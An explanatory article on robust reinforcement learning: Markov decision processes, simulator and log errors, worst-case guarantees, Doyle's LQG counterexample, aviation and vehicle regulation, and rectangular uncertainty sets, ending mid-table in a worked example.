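# Robustness guarantees for reinforcement learning in real-world use, and how disturbance models are chosen

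## Reinforcement learning and how deployment differs from training

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called a policy. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of robots trained in simulation, describes policies that have beaten human champions at drone racing and guided four-legged robots over difficult ground.

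In many physical applications, the program learns in a simulator or from records of past operation, because early mistakes on the real machine would cost money and break things. Engineers then transfer the learned policy to the real system, where conditions never exactly match those in training. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to find policies that still perform well despite this mismatch. A robustness guarantee is a lower bound on a policy's performance that holds for a stated range of mismatches.

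### The Markov decision process

Nearly all of the theory rests on one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states $s$, the situations the system can be in;
- a set of actions $a$ open to the decision-maker;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $r(s, a, s')$, a number that scores each step;
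- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. These transition probabilities together make up the dynamics.

A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, each shrunk by the discount:

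$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Because chance plays a part, researchers compare policies by their expected return. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when it starts in state $s$. For the best possible policy, the value function $V^{*}$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r(s, a, s') + \gamma V^{*}(s') \,\bigr]$$

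In words, the value of a state is the reward of the best next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. The equation turns a problem about an endless future into one about a single step. To solve it, one puts any guess for the values into the right-hand side, then repeats with the result as the new guess. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), explains that each round reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Finding the best policy is therefore routine when the transition probabilities are known and the states are few.

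A three-state example from Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows the pieces at work. From a state called Start, action 1 leads to Good with probability $p$ and to Bad otherwise. Action 2 swaps the two probabilities. Good pays a reward of 1, Bad pays nothing, and both lead straight back to Start. Take $p = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that always picks action 1 has the value

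$$V(\text{Start}) = \frac{\gamma p}{1 - \gamma^2} = \frac{0.72}{0.19} \approx 3.79$$

which makes Good worth $1 + 0.9 \times 3.79 \approx 4.41$ and Bad worth about 3.41. The Bellman equation confirms the choice. Action 1 yields $0.9 \times (0.8 \times 4.41 + 0.2 \times 3.41) \approx 3.79$, while switching to action 2 for one step yields only about 3.25.

Now suppose $p$ is 0.8 in training but 0.3 in the real system. The same policy earns 1.42, and the action it has learned to avoid would have earned 3.32. Training would not have revealed the problem, because the policy was the best one for the training model.

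### Where the nominal model comes from

The nominal model is the dynamics and reward a policy trains on. It usually comes from a simulator or a log of past data.

A simulator computes the next state from equations of physics, which leave out some real effects. Most robot simulators, for example, treat the parts of a robot as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate under load. The parameters may also be wrong, since friction and inertia are hard to measure and change over time. And because the simulator advances in small discrete time steps, numerical error accumulates over a long task. Developers accept much of this error to keep simulation fast. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots, notes that simplified contact physics and coarse time steps can produce motion that looks right but is dynamically wrong.

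These errors do more harm when a policy is learned than when a human designs it. The algorithm searches the simulator for high return, and some of the highest returns may occur where the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation simply by exploiting such inaccuracies.

The survey also distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the world, for instance the average distance between their predictions of the next state. The performance gap is the difference in one policy's expected return, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. Closing the reality gap completely is impossible, but also unnecessary if the policy is robust to the remaining difference. The survey defines the aim of transfer as making the performance gap small. A robot that stands still in both simulation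 and reality would meet that definition, so a useful aim must also take the level of return into account.

Some systems have no good simulator. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives data-centre cooling plants and the handling of deformable objects as examples. Operators often do have a log from the existing controller, however. Similarly, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that hospitals cannot run new experiments on past patients and must learn from the records on file. Particle accelerators are another candidate for learning from logs, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), because they keep large operating histories and live trials are costly.

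The simplest way to estimate a nominal model from a log is to count transitions. If action $a$ appears $N(s,a)$ times in state $s$, the estimate of $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the fraction of those times in which $s'$ came next. In the three-state example, ten trials of action 1 with eight arrivals in Good would give the estimate $p = 0.8$. But if the true value were 0.6, ten trials would still produce eight or more arrivals in Good about one time in six.

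Logged data may also be a poor match for the best policy, because it records what the old controller did. Chi and colleagues measure this mismatch by dividing how often the best policy would visit a state and action by how often that pair appears in the data, then taking the largest ratio over all pairs. If the best policy spends 10 percent of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1 percent of the log, the ratio is at least 100. The amount of data their algorithm needs grows in proportion to this ratio. If a pair never appears, there is no data for estimating what follows it, so their procedure assigns equal probability to every next state as a placeholder.

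Ordinary learning algorithms handle such gaps in the data badly. The Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions, so the algorithm tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated for lack of data, and the error then spreads to the states that lead there. A log can also be out of date. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) treats poor coverage and a changed environment as separate limits on what can be learned from old data. A larger log from the same period may improve coverage, but it can't show how the environment has changed since.

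### Why deployment departs from training

Departures from the nominal model have at least five causes, and they respond to different remedies.

Estimation error comes from finite data. It is the easiest of the five to handle, because it shrinks as relevant observations accumulate and statistical methods can roughly estimate its likely size.

Training longer in a simulator fits the policy more closely to that simulator but does not reduce the simulator's error. Measuring that error requires data from the real system.

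Drift means that the world changes after training, so a nominal model that was accurate on the first day may be poor a year later. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) mentions a pump that loses efficiency and motor wear that no sensor measures. Battery voltage also varies with temperature and age, and it falls under load. Motor torque falls with it, so a mobile robot can have less torque than its simulation predicts just when it needs to accelerate hard.

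Some differences between training and deployment are deliberate, as when an attacker tampers with sensor readings. An attacker who knows the policy can look for the disturbance that harms it most, so the worst case may be the one to expect. Natural disturbances, such as changes in friction, are not chosen to cause harm. Their worst case may be very unlikely, and planning for it is a precaution.

The last cause is a wrongly specified reward. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the owners of a system often don't know clearly what they want to optimize. They train a policy on one metric, then discover that others they care about have got worse. A more accurate model of the dynamics does not fix this, because the policy would still optimize the wrong objective.

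### Where the departure enters

Departures can also be sorted by where they enter the loop between policy and system. An earlier review, *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, grouped robust methods under transitions and rewards, disturbances, actions, and observations. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark, uses six places: dynamics, observation, action, reward, timing, and the appearance or layout of the scene.

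The *dynamics* can differ between training and deployment, so that the same action in the same state has a different effect. When a robot hand grips an object, the real surfaces deform, stick and slip, and the friction depends on how fast they slide. Simulators often replace this with contact at single points and a simplified friction law, so a grasp that held in simulation may fail on the real robot. Even one wrong physical parameter can make a policy fail. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a humanoid walk, then varied parameters such as pole length, joint damping and contact friction. In many instances the trained policy failed completely.

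*Observation.* The system behaves as expected, but the policy receives a wrong sensor reading. A robot's inertial sensors, which track its motion, drift. Other sensors freeze at an old value for a while, or drop out and send a default number.

The action the hardware carries out can differ from the one the policy commands. Motor electronics cap the current. They can also ignore very small commands, and gears have play in them, so a fine adjustment may produce no movement.

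The reward in deployment differs from the reward in training. A simulator can detect exactly when two bodies collide and subtract points for it, but a real robot may have no sensor to detect this. The difference matters most for controllers that keep using the reward signal while they run.

Sensor readings or commands can arrive late in deployment. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite a robot vehicle with significant delays in its braking system. In their later experiments, delays of up to 20 time steps in observations or actions lowered performance even though the agents had trained with those delays.

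The scene can look different in deployment than it did in training, even when the cameras work and the physics is right. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a real robotic hand, lists changing light and blocked views among the causes of errors in estimating an object's position. Chen and colleagues also include a goal or object that someone has moved in this category, though moving it can change the dynamics and the reward as well as the image.

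The cause of a disturbance does not determine where it enters the system. Wear can change a robot's dynamics and also loosen its gears, and an attacker can push the robot or alter its camera feed. Where a disturbance enters is also partly a modeling choice. If the hardware distorts a command in a way that depends only on the current state and the command, one can include the distortion in the transition probabilities and treat it as a change in dynamics. A fixed delay can be handled similarly if the state includes the most recent commands. A false sensor reading is harder to treat this way because its effect depends on how the particular policy uses it. A guarantee about dynamics may therefore cover a faulty motor but not a faulty sensor.

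### The max-min objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes expected return on the nominal model. Robust reinforcement learning replaces that single model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which contains all the dynamics $P$ and reward functions $r$ against which the policy must perform well. Writing $J(\pi; P, r)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $P$ and $r$, the objective is

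$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{(P,\, r) \in \mathcal{U}} \; J(\pi; P, r)$$

A policy's worst-case return is its lowest expected return across all members of the set. The chosen policy is the one with the highest worst-case return. Many papers vary only the dynamics and keep the reward fixed.

The formula is commonly read as a game. The decision-maker picks a policy, and an adversary, often called Nature, responds with the member of the set that is worst for that policy. In Grand-Clément's basic version, Nature chooses once, before the process starts, and can't change its choice. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe Nature as choosing again at every step, which gives it more power.

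In the three-state example, suppose the engineers know only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Always taking action 1 has a worst-case return of 1.42, at $p = 0.3$. Always taking action 2 has a worst-case return of 0.95, at $p = 0.8$. Tossing a fair coin at every visit to Start gives a return of 2.37 whatever $p$ is. No policy can guarantee more, because $p$ could be 0.5, where the two actions are equally good and every policy gives 2.37. But if $p$ is 0.8, the coin policy's return is 1.42 lower than the 3.79 from always taking action 1. This loss is usually called conservatism. If the engineers could rule out values of $p$ below 0.5, always taking action 1 would match the coin policy's worst case and lose nothing at $p = 0.8$.

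## What a robustness guarantee promises and why deployments ask for one

In the three-state example, a policy that always takes action 1 earns at least 1.42 as long as $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.8. This is a guarantee on worst-case return. People also use "robust" to mean four other things, and a policy can meet one of these standards but fail the rest.

### Five promises

A guarantee on *worst-case return* sets a minimum $z$ for the policy's expected return in every member of the uncertainty set:

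$$\min_{(P,\,r)\in\mathcal{U}} J(\pi; P, r) \ge z$$

"Worst" refers to the environment. Within each environment, the return is still averaged over random outcomes, so a single run can return much less than $z$. For example, a policy that returns 10 in nine runs out of ten and −40 in the tenth has an expected return of 5.

A *safe return estimate* is a lower bound that holds with a stated probability. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, define it for cases where the policy must come from a fixed log of data $D$ and nobody knows the true transition probabilities $P^{*}$. An estimate $\tilde{\rho}(\pi)$ is safe with probability $1-\delta$ if

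$$\Pr\bigl[\,\tilde{\rho}(\pi) \le J(\pi; P^{*}) \,\big|\, D\,\bigr] \ge 1-\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the estimate has at most a 5 percent chance of being too high. The formula uses the Bayesian reading of that figure, in which the log is fixed and the 5 percent expresses the remaining doubt about the true dynamics, so it depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. The frequentist reading instead treats the dynamics as fixed and the log as random. If a great many hospitals with the same true dynamics each collected a log and applied the same method, at most about 5 percent of them would get an estimate that was too high.

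Domain randomization trains a policy on many simulated environments, aiming for a good *average return* over a chosen distribution $\mu$ of environments, $\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}[J(\pi;P)]$. A good average does not guarantee a minimum return in any particular environment. For example, if the return cannot exceed 10 and averages 7, it could still be zero in 30 percent of environments.

A *safety constraint* limits a cost that the designer counts separately from the reward, such as collisions or overheating. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, require the expected total discounted cost $C$ to stay within a budget $B$ throughout the uncertainty set:

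$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} C(\pi; P) \le B$$

The environment with the highest cost may not be the one with the lowest return. A slippery floor may cause collisions, while a weak motor may only slow the robot. The limit also applies to expected cost, so violations can still occur. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, a limit of 0.1 allows a collision in one run out of ten, or in more if collisions happen late, because discounting reduces their cost.

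In control theory, the engineering of feedback systems, a system is *stable* if it settles back to its target after a small push. It is *robustly stable* if it does so under every model in the uncertainty set. Engineers often express robust stability as a margin, which is how far one quantity, such as a motor's strength, can depart from its nominal value before the system becomes unstable.

Stability and a bound on discounted return are different guarantees, and neither implies the other. A stable system may still earn a poor return because it settles slowly or wastes energy. An unstable system can have a bounded return. Suppose a drone's distance from its target grows by 5 percent at every step, and the reward is minus that distance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each term of the return is 0.945 times the one before, so for a starting distance of 1 the terms add up to about −18, even though the drone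 keeps moving away from its target.

Some applications need several of these properties at once. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), treats robustness, safety and generalization as separate requirements and gives the driverless car as an example. The car has to withstand tampering with its cameras, avoid crashes during training as well as in use, and cope with new cities and seasons.

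### The guarantee as an argument

A guarantee on worst-case return has the form of a short argument:

1. The true environment lies in the uncertainty set.
2. The policy's worst-case return over that set is at least $z$.
3. Therefore the policy's return in the true environment is at least $z$.

The logic is trivial, so everything depends on the premises. Engineers can sometimes prove the second by calculation. They are rarely certain of the first, but they may be able to give it a probability. Whenever the truth lies in the set, the return is at least $z$, and therefore

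$$\Pr\bigl[\,J(\pi; P^{*}) \ge z\,\bigr] \;\ge\; \Pr\bigl[\,P^{*} \in \mathcal{U}\,\bigr]$$

If the set is a 95 percent confidence region for the dynamics, $z$ is a lower bound on the true return with at least 95 percent confidence. If the calculation of $z$ also has a 1 percent chance of error, the confidence falls to 94 percent at worst.

The inequality applies in only one direction, because a bound can hold even when the truth lies outside the set. Suppose $p$ is 0.9, above the assumed range of 0.3 to 0.8. Always taking action 1 then earns 4.26, above its guaranteed 1.42, but always taking action 2 earns 0.47, below its guaranteed 0.95. An error in the set can therefore invalidate the guarantee for some policies but not others. Petrik and Russell use this fact to reduce conservatism. They point out that a confidence region protects all policies at once, when only the policy that the operator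 will deploy needs protection.

The first premise can fail because the set contains the wrong kind of disturbance. Queeney and colleagues criticize popular methods for assuming a specific form of disturbance, such as a push or an altered action, because these methods may give no protection when the designer doesn't know what form the disturbance will take. The true dynamics can also drift out of a set that once contained them. With logged data, the probability attached to the set is valid only if the recorded transitions came from the dynamics the policy will face, so it does not hold for an out-of-date log.

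The second premise usually fails because someone has overestimated the worst-case return. Any disturbance that a search finds shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. If engineers tested action 1 at $p$ = 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, they would find a lowest return of 1.89, although the true minimum over the range is 1.42. Training against an adversary has the same weakness, since a poorly trained adversary makes the policy look more robust than it is. An exact answer may be impractical to compute. According to Xu and colleagues, the max-min problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Researchers therefore restrict the shape of the set to make the calculation manageable, but the restricted set may fit the real disturbances less well.

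The conclusion may be of little use even when both premises are true. Widening the set makes the first premise more likely to be true, but it can only lower $z$ or leave it unchanged. If the engineers allowed $p$ to take any value from 0 to 1, the guarantee for action 1 would fall to zero. Every policy already achieves at least zero, because no reward in the example is negative.

### Average against worst case

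The choice between an average and a worst-case criterion can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose that 95 percent of possible environments are ordinary and 5 percent are harsh:

| | Ordinary (95%) | Harsh (5%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | −50 | 7 | −50 |
| Policy B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A is better on average but worse than B in the worst case. An operator with thousands of independent sites that can absorb losses at some of them has good reason to choose A. The owner of a single site may prefer B, because A carries a 5 percent chance of losing 50.

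The averages depend on 5 percent of environments being harsh. Policies A and B have the same average when the share is one in twelve, about 8.3 percent. If engineers had sampled 100 environments and found five harsh ones, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1.6 to 11.3 percent. That range includes 8.3 percent, so they could not tell from this sample which policy was better on average.

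The worst-case criterion has the opposite problem because it ignores how common harsh environments are. If only one environment in a million were harsh, A would average almost 10, but the criterion would still select B for its better worst case. Removing the harsh environment from the uncertainty set would change the choice to A. Whether engineers include one rare case can therefore affect the choice more than everything else they know.

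Xu and colleagues describe a compromise, the distributionally robust formulation, which treats the distribution of environments as uncertain. If the engineers knew only that the harsh share was between 2 and 8 percent, A's lowest possible average would be 5.2, so they would choose A. If the share could reach 10 percent, A's lowest average would be 4, and they would choose B. This approach uses what the engineers know about frequencies without relying on an exact figure.

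### Optimal for the nominal model, with no margin

A policy that is optimal on the nominal model can still fail when that model is slightly wrong. In *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978), the control theorist John Doyle showed that linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulators, an important class of optimal controllers, have no guaranteed margin for such errors.

In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the dynamics are linear, the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the control effort, and Gaussian noise affects both the motion and the measurements. Engineers can calculate the optimal controller exactly. It combines a filter, which estimates the state from the noisy measurements, with a feedback rule, which acts on the estimate. Earlier work had shown that the optimal feedback rule has a large stability margin if the controller can measure the state exactly. With a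 single control input, the system stays stable for any actuator strength above half the nominal value. Doyle asked whether any such margin remains when the controller has to rely on the filter.

His counterexample has two state variables and one control input. Let $m$ be the true strength of the actuator, with $m = 1$ in the nominal model. The penalty on state errors determines the gain $f$ of the feedback rule, and the assumed noise determines the gain $d$ of the filter. The system can be stable only if

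$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

With $d = f = 10$, the system is stable only if the actuator's strength is between 0.92 and 1.01 times the value in the model, so an actuator 2 percent stronger than predicted would make it unstable. Larger gains shrink this range toward 1 from both sides, and the designer can make the gains arbitrarily large by changing the penalty and the assumed noise. Each of these controllers is optimal for its nominal problem, so no stability margin, however small, holds for all LQG controllers.

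Some LQG controllers tolerate large errors, but a designer has to check for this separately. The same applies to reinforcement learning, because a perfect learning algorithm, given Doyle's problem as its nominal model, would converge to Doyle's fragile controller.

### Why deployments ask for guarantees

In their 2019 paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine challenges that hold reinforcement learning back in real systems:

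- learning from a fixed log of another controller's behavior;
- learning on the real system from few samples;
- large, continuous ranges of states and actions;
- safety constraints that the policy should never or rarely violate;
- conditions that are partly hidden or change over time;
- rewards that are unspecified, conflicting or sensitive to risk;
- operators who want to understand the policy's actions;
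- the need to compute actions in real time;
- delays in sensors, actuators or rewards.

In later experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined several of these challenges in simulated tasks, and two leading algorithms failed quickly even at mild settings. A robustness guarantee is relevant mainly to logged data, safety constraints, changing conditions and delays. It does not make a policy faster or easier to explain.

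The need for a guarantee is clearest where trials are costly, as in Petrik and Russell's examples of medical care and agriculture. Suppose a hospital's current treatment rule earns 100 on some measure and the best estimate for a new rule is 120. If the safe estimate for the new rule is 105, the hospital has a good case for switching. If it is 60, the hospital might keep the current rule or collect more data, even though the best estimate is still 120. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, system owners usually insist on a minimum level of performance and often decide whether to grant access based on how well the first policy performs.

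Physical systems can damage themselves and their surroundings. An algorithm trained on an existing controller's logs may have no example of the most important failure to learn from, because a competent controller rarely has accidents. In many cases, operators have also never written down the safety limits.

The effects of some decisions also take a long time to appear. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe systems that act once an hour or once in several months, and drug therapies whose results take months to appear. By the time a hospital notices that a treatment policy is flawed, the policy may already have affected many patients, so monitoring cannot replace a check before deployment when feedback is this slow.

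Judging a policy by its average performance is harder to justify when someone may attack it. An attacker who could create the harsh environment in the table at will could hold policy A to −50 every time. Xu and colleagues review attacks that alter a policy's observations to lure it into a state the attacker has chosen. They also cite work in which the attacker trains an opponent whose ordinary behavior confuses the policy.

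### What regulators ask for

Regulators are another source of demand, though they ask for something broader than a bound on return. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised learning (from labelled data) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data), and that EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. The proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone-regulation site 120mAGL.

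In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence. This draft guidance covers reinforcement learning, which NPA 2025-07 left for later. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent during the operation.

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) wrote that applicants should show that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". EASA expects the evidence to include robustness testing and performance monitoring, and suggests that authorities ask whether validation covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) also treat the definition of this domain as central to EASA's approach.

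A declared domain resembles an uncertainty set, since both define where the system must perform well. But a domain describes operating conditions, such as a range of weather, and an engineer still has to work out which dynamics could occur under them. EASA's conference paper does not require a bound on worst-case return. An applicant could use such a bound as supporting evidence, but would also have to show that the uncertainty set matched the domain.

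One principle in the US Federal Aviation Administration's August 2024 roadmap for AI safety is to distinguish "learned AI", which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning AI", which continues to change (FAA, 2024). The distinction matters because a guarantee calculated for one policy no longer applies once further training changes that policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report archived by the US government, notes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

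Regulation has moved faster for road vehicles. On June 24, 2026, the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls it the first international regulation for such systems. The forum's proposal for a global technical regulation, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor vehicles after deployment. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can perform the whole driving task safely.

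These requirements apply to the driving system as a whole, and the summary does not single out any learning method, so a car with a policy trained by reinforcement learning would presumably have to meet them too. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the working group said at a session in March that the draft rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

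*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) shows how developers might build a safety case for a learned policy. It adapts AMLAS, a method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, and applies it to a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without collision. A worst-case guarantee could supply one step in such an argument, but the developer would still have to defend the disturbance model it assumes.

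### The case for testing, averages or adaptation

Many deployments manage without a formal guarantee, for good reasons. Engineers can test a policy on the real system without specifying an uncertainty set. If it fails in none of 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The trials include whatever disturbances the real system produces, even ones nobody thought to model. The UN driving rules emphasize road tests and monitoring, so they are closer to this approach than to max-min optimization.

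Testing, however, relies on future conditions resembling those of the trials. It is also impractical for very rare failures. 120mAGL gives EASA's threshold for an "extremely improbable" event as less than once in a billion operating hours. Demonstrating such a low rate by trials alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for more than 340 years. A return guarantee with 95 percent confidence would not demonstrate it either. For failures this rare, engineers also need physical knowledge and backup systems.

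Average performance is a sensible aim when failures are small, reversible and spread over many independent uses. In the earlier table, choosing B over A loses 2 per environment on average, or 2,000 across a thousand sites. A company that recommends films can probably accept some poor recommendations in exchange for better ones overall. But the average may still hide a group of users whom the policy always serves badly, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend checking the worst-case user as well as the average reward.

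Adaptation may avoid much of the trade-off. Suppose a policy could detect which environment it was in, then behave like A in ordinary environments and B in harsh ones. If detection reduced its return by $c$, its average return would be $9.75 - c$ and its worst case $5 - c$. With $c = 1$, it would average 8.75, better than A, and still return 4 in the harsh environment. A fixed policy chosen for its worst case does not get this benefit.

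An adaptive policy has to detect the harsh environment before the damage occurs. If the loss of 50 comes from the first collision, the policy has nothing to learn from beforehand. Adaptation can also complicate approval if it requires further training in service, which EASA's 2025 proposal reportedly excludes. A policy can instead adapt by using past observations to choose its actions while its trained parameters stay fixed. Grand-Clément's general definition of a policy includes such history-dependent policies, so engineers can ask for the worst-case return of an adaptive policy as they would for any other.

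## Whether disturbances in different states are independent or linked

To calculate a worst-case return, engineers have to decide which disturbances can occur together. For example, a warehouse robot might have a separate state for each aisle. If the whole floor has the same surface, one friction coefficient applies in every state, but if spills can happen anywhere, each aisle may have its own. The range of possible friction could be the same in both cases, but the uncertainty set for spills includes combinations that a uniform floor rules out, such as a slippery aisle next to a dry one. The choice between these sets affects both the size of the guarantee and how hard it is to compute.

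### Three shapes of uncertainty set

A robust MDP is a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. Researchers sort these sets by how freely the adversary can combine disturbances:

- *Rectangular by state and action*, or (s,a)-rectangular: the adversary chooses the next-state probabilities separately for every pair of state and action, so $\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}$.
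- *Rectangular by state*, or s-rectangular: the adversary chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked, so $\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{P}_{s}$.
- *Non-rectangular*: a choice in one state restricts the choices in others.

The name comes from rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, where the range of $y$ is the same whatever $x$ is, unlike in a disc. A set is rectangular by state if, for any two of its members, combining the probabilities for some states from one with those for the remaining states from the other always produces a member of the set. The uniform floor example does not meet this condition, because mixing a wet floor with a dry one produces a floor that is wet only in places.

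In the three-state example with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.8, only Start has uncertain transitions, so the set is rectangular by state. It is not rectangular by state and action, because the same $p$ governs both actions. If the engineers ignored this link, they would let action 1 reach Good with any probability from 0.3 to 0.8 and action 2 with any probability from 0.2 to 0.7. The adversary could then choose 0.3 and 0.2 together. The coin policy's guarantee would fall from 2.37 to 1.18, and the best policy would be to take action 1 every time, with a guarantee of 1.42.

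Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, which already used sets that are rectangular by state and action. Much of the modern theory of these sets comes from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Wiesemann and colleagues introduced the term "s-rectangular" in a 2013 paper on the broader class.

### The robust Bellman operator

For a set that is rectangular by state, a modified Bellman equation gives the best worst-case return. Its right-hand side is the robust Bellman operator $T$, which turns a guess $v$ for the values of all states into a new guess:

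$$(Tv)(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \; \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \; \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \,\bigr]$$

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Guess a value for every state.
2. In one state, consider each way of dividing probability among the actions, and find the transition probabilities in $\mathcal{P}_s$ that make the reward plus discounted next value as low as possible.
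3. Keep the division of probability for which this minimum is highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in every other state, then use the results as the next guess.

Step 2 finds the worst case in one state without considering any other. This is valid because, in a rectangular set, the adversary can combine its worst choices for all the states into a single environment that is also in the set. That environment is the worst from every starting state.

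When the policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states. Its actions are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the negative of the original reward. Standard algorithms can therefore find the policy's worst-case return. On the uniform floor, however, step 2 might combine a slippery surface in one aisle with a dry one in the next, which cannot both occur.

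The repeated calculation converges because the operator is a contraction, which means it brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, then for any fixed action and transition probabilities, the results of one step differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the step takes a weighted average of the next-state values and multiplies it by $\gamma$. Taking a minimum and then a maximum can't widen that gap, so the error shrinks at least as fast as in ordinary value iteration. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it falls below 1 percent of its original size within 44 rounds.

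The shape of the set determines what kind of policy is optimal. If the set is rectangular by state and action, the adversary's worst response to one action does not depend on how often the policy takes the others. The operator then simplifies to

$$(Tv)(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{P_{s,a} \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} P_{s,a}(s')\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \,\bigr]$$

and some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. If the set is only rectangular by state, an optimal policy may have to randomize, as the coin policy does. It still needs no memory, provided that the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. (These results also assume that the set is closed.) Grand-Clément shows that the number of actions a policy has to mix in a state is at most one more than the dimension of $\mathcal{P}_s$. With one unknown parameter per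 state, two actions are enough.

A small example shows why randomizing helps. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8 in the nominal model, and each unit of disturbance lowers an action's value by 2. The adversary has three units to divide between the actions. If the policy always takes the better action, the adversary applies all three units to it and lowers the value to 4. If the policy chooses by tossing a fair coin, each unit lowers the expected value by 1 whichever action it is applied to, so the value is $9 - 3 = 6$. If the engineers had allowed three units against each action independently, the best guarantee would have been 4.

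*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies sets with such a shared budget in each state. Wiesemann and colleagues had earlier used commercial solvers for the max-min problem in each state, which was practical mainly for small problems. The new method breaks that problem into simpler ones. For each action, it computes the least disturbance that would bring the value down to a given level. The state's new value is the lowest level for which these amounts add up to no more than the budget. In the example, reaching level 6 takes two units against the first action and one against the second, which uses the whole budget.

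Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary Markov decision process. Computing time is therefore no longer a strong reason to treat linked actions in a state as independent, at least for the sets these algorithms cover.

### The price of assuming independence

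An example in Grand-Clément's notes shows what happens when the link runs between states. It has two starting states, here called Drive and Slide, and a parameter $p$ between 0 and 1. One can think of $p$ as how slippery the floor is, which makes driving harder but sliding a crate easier. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts. The expected rewards are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
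|---|---|---|
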